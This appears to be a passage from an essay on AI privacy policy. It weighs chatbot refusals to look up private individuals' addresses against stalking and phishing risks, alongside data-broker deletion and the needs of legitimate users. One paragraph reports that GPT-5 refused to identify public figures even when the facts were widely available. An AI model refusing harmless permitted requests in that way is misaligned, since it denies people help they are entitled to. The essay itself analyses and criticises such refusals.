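Refusals are most useful against people who act on impulse. A man who is angry with his former partner may give up if a chatbot won't find her new address. But he can ask another chatbot or use a search engine, so the refusal protects her only if he won't make that small extra effort.

Deletion by data brokers is the only measure in the table that hinders both the casual user and the scammer with an open model. It helps more against stalking than phishing, because brokers sell the home addresses that stalkers want, while a phisher can get a name, a job and a work email address from a staff page that no broker controls.

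A criminal who has the practice's accounts doesn't need a model to find or recall personal details. Anthropic's reports show that a company can cut off such people when they use its models, though usually after they have done some damage. Deleting records from data brokers can also limit what criminals can steal in the future.

### People with good reasons to look someone up

Strict refusals to look up private individuals would hinder journalists who need to find witnesses, tenants who want to check that a landlord is real, and people who want to know whether someone they met online is lying. A reliable identity check might have protected the women whom a man posing as an American football player allegedly defrauded. The refusals would not stop a scammer who uses an open model.

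Models already refuse some harmless questions. *ToolSmith* (2026), a study of agents that search with text and images, found that GPT-5 declined to identify people even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure. The evaluation counted these refusals as wrong, so GPT-5 scored below much smaller open models on some tests.

Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on how many of the people asking mean harm and how many of those would give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot for private individuals' addresses, that 100 of them mean harm, and that half of those 100 would stop looking after a refusal. Refusing everyone then prevents 50 dangerous searches and turns away 9,900 people who mean no harm, or 198 for each search prevented. That ratio may be acceptable for a home address, because a stalker could use it to find and kill someone, but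 it would be far too high for a dentist's office number.

The chatbot also can't easily tell when people are asking about themselves. The volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* used an agent's report on their own online traces to get pages removed, and a model that refused all such requests would have denied them that help. European law limits the right to erasure with exceptions for freedom of expression and some research. A chatbot could make a similar compromise by withholding home addresses but confirming where someone works. This would help a journalist reach a source through an employer, but it would also give a phisher most of the information he needs.
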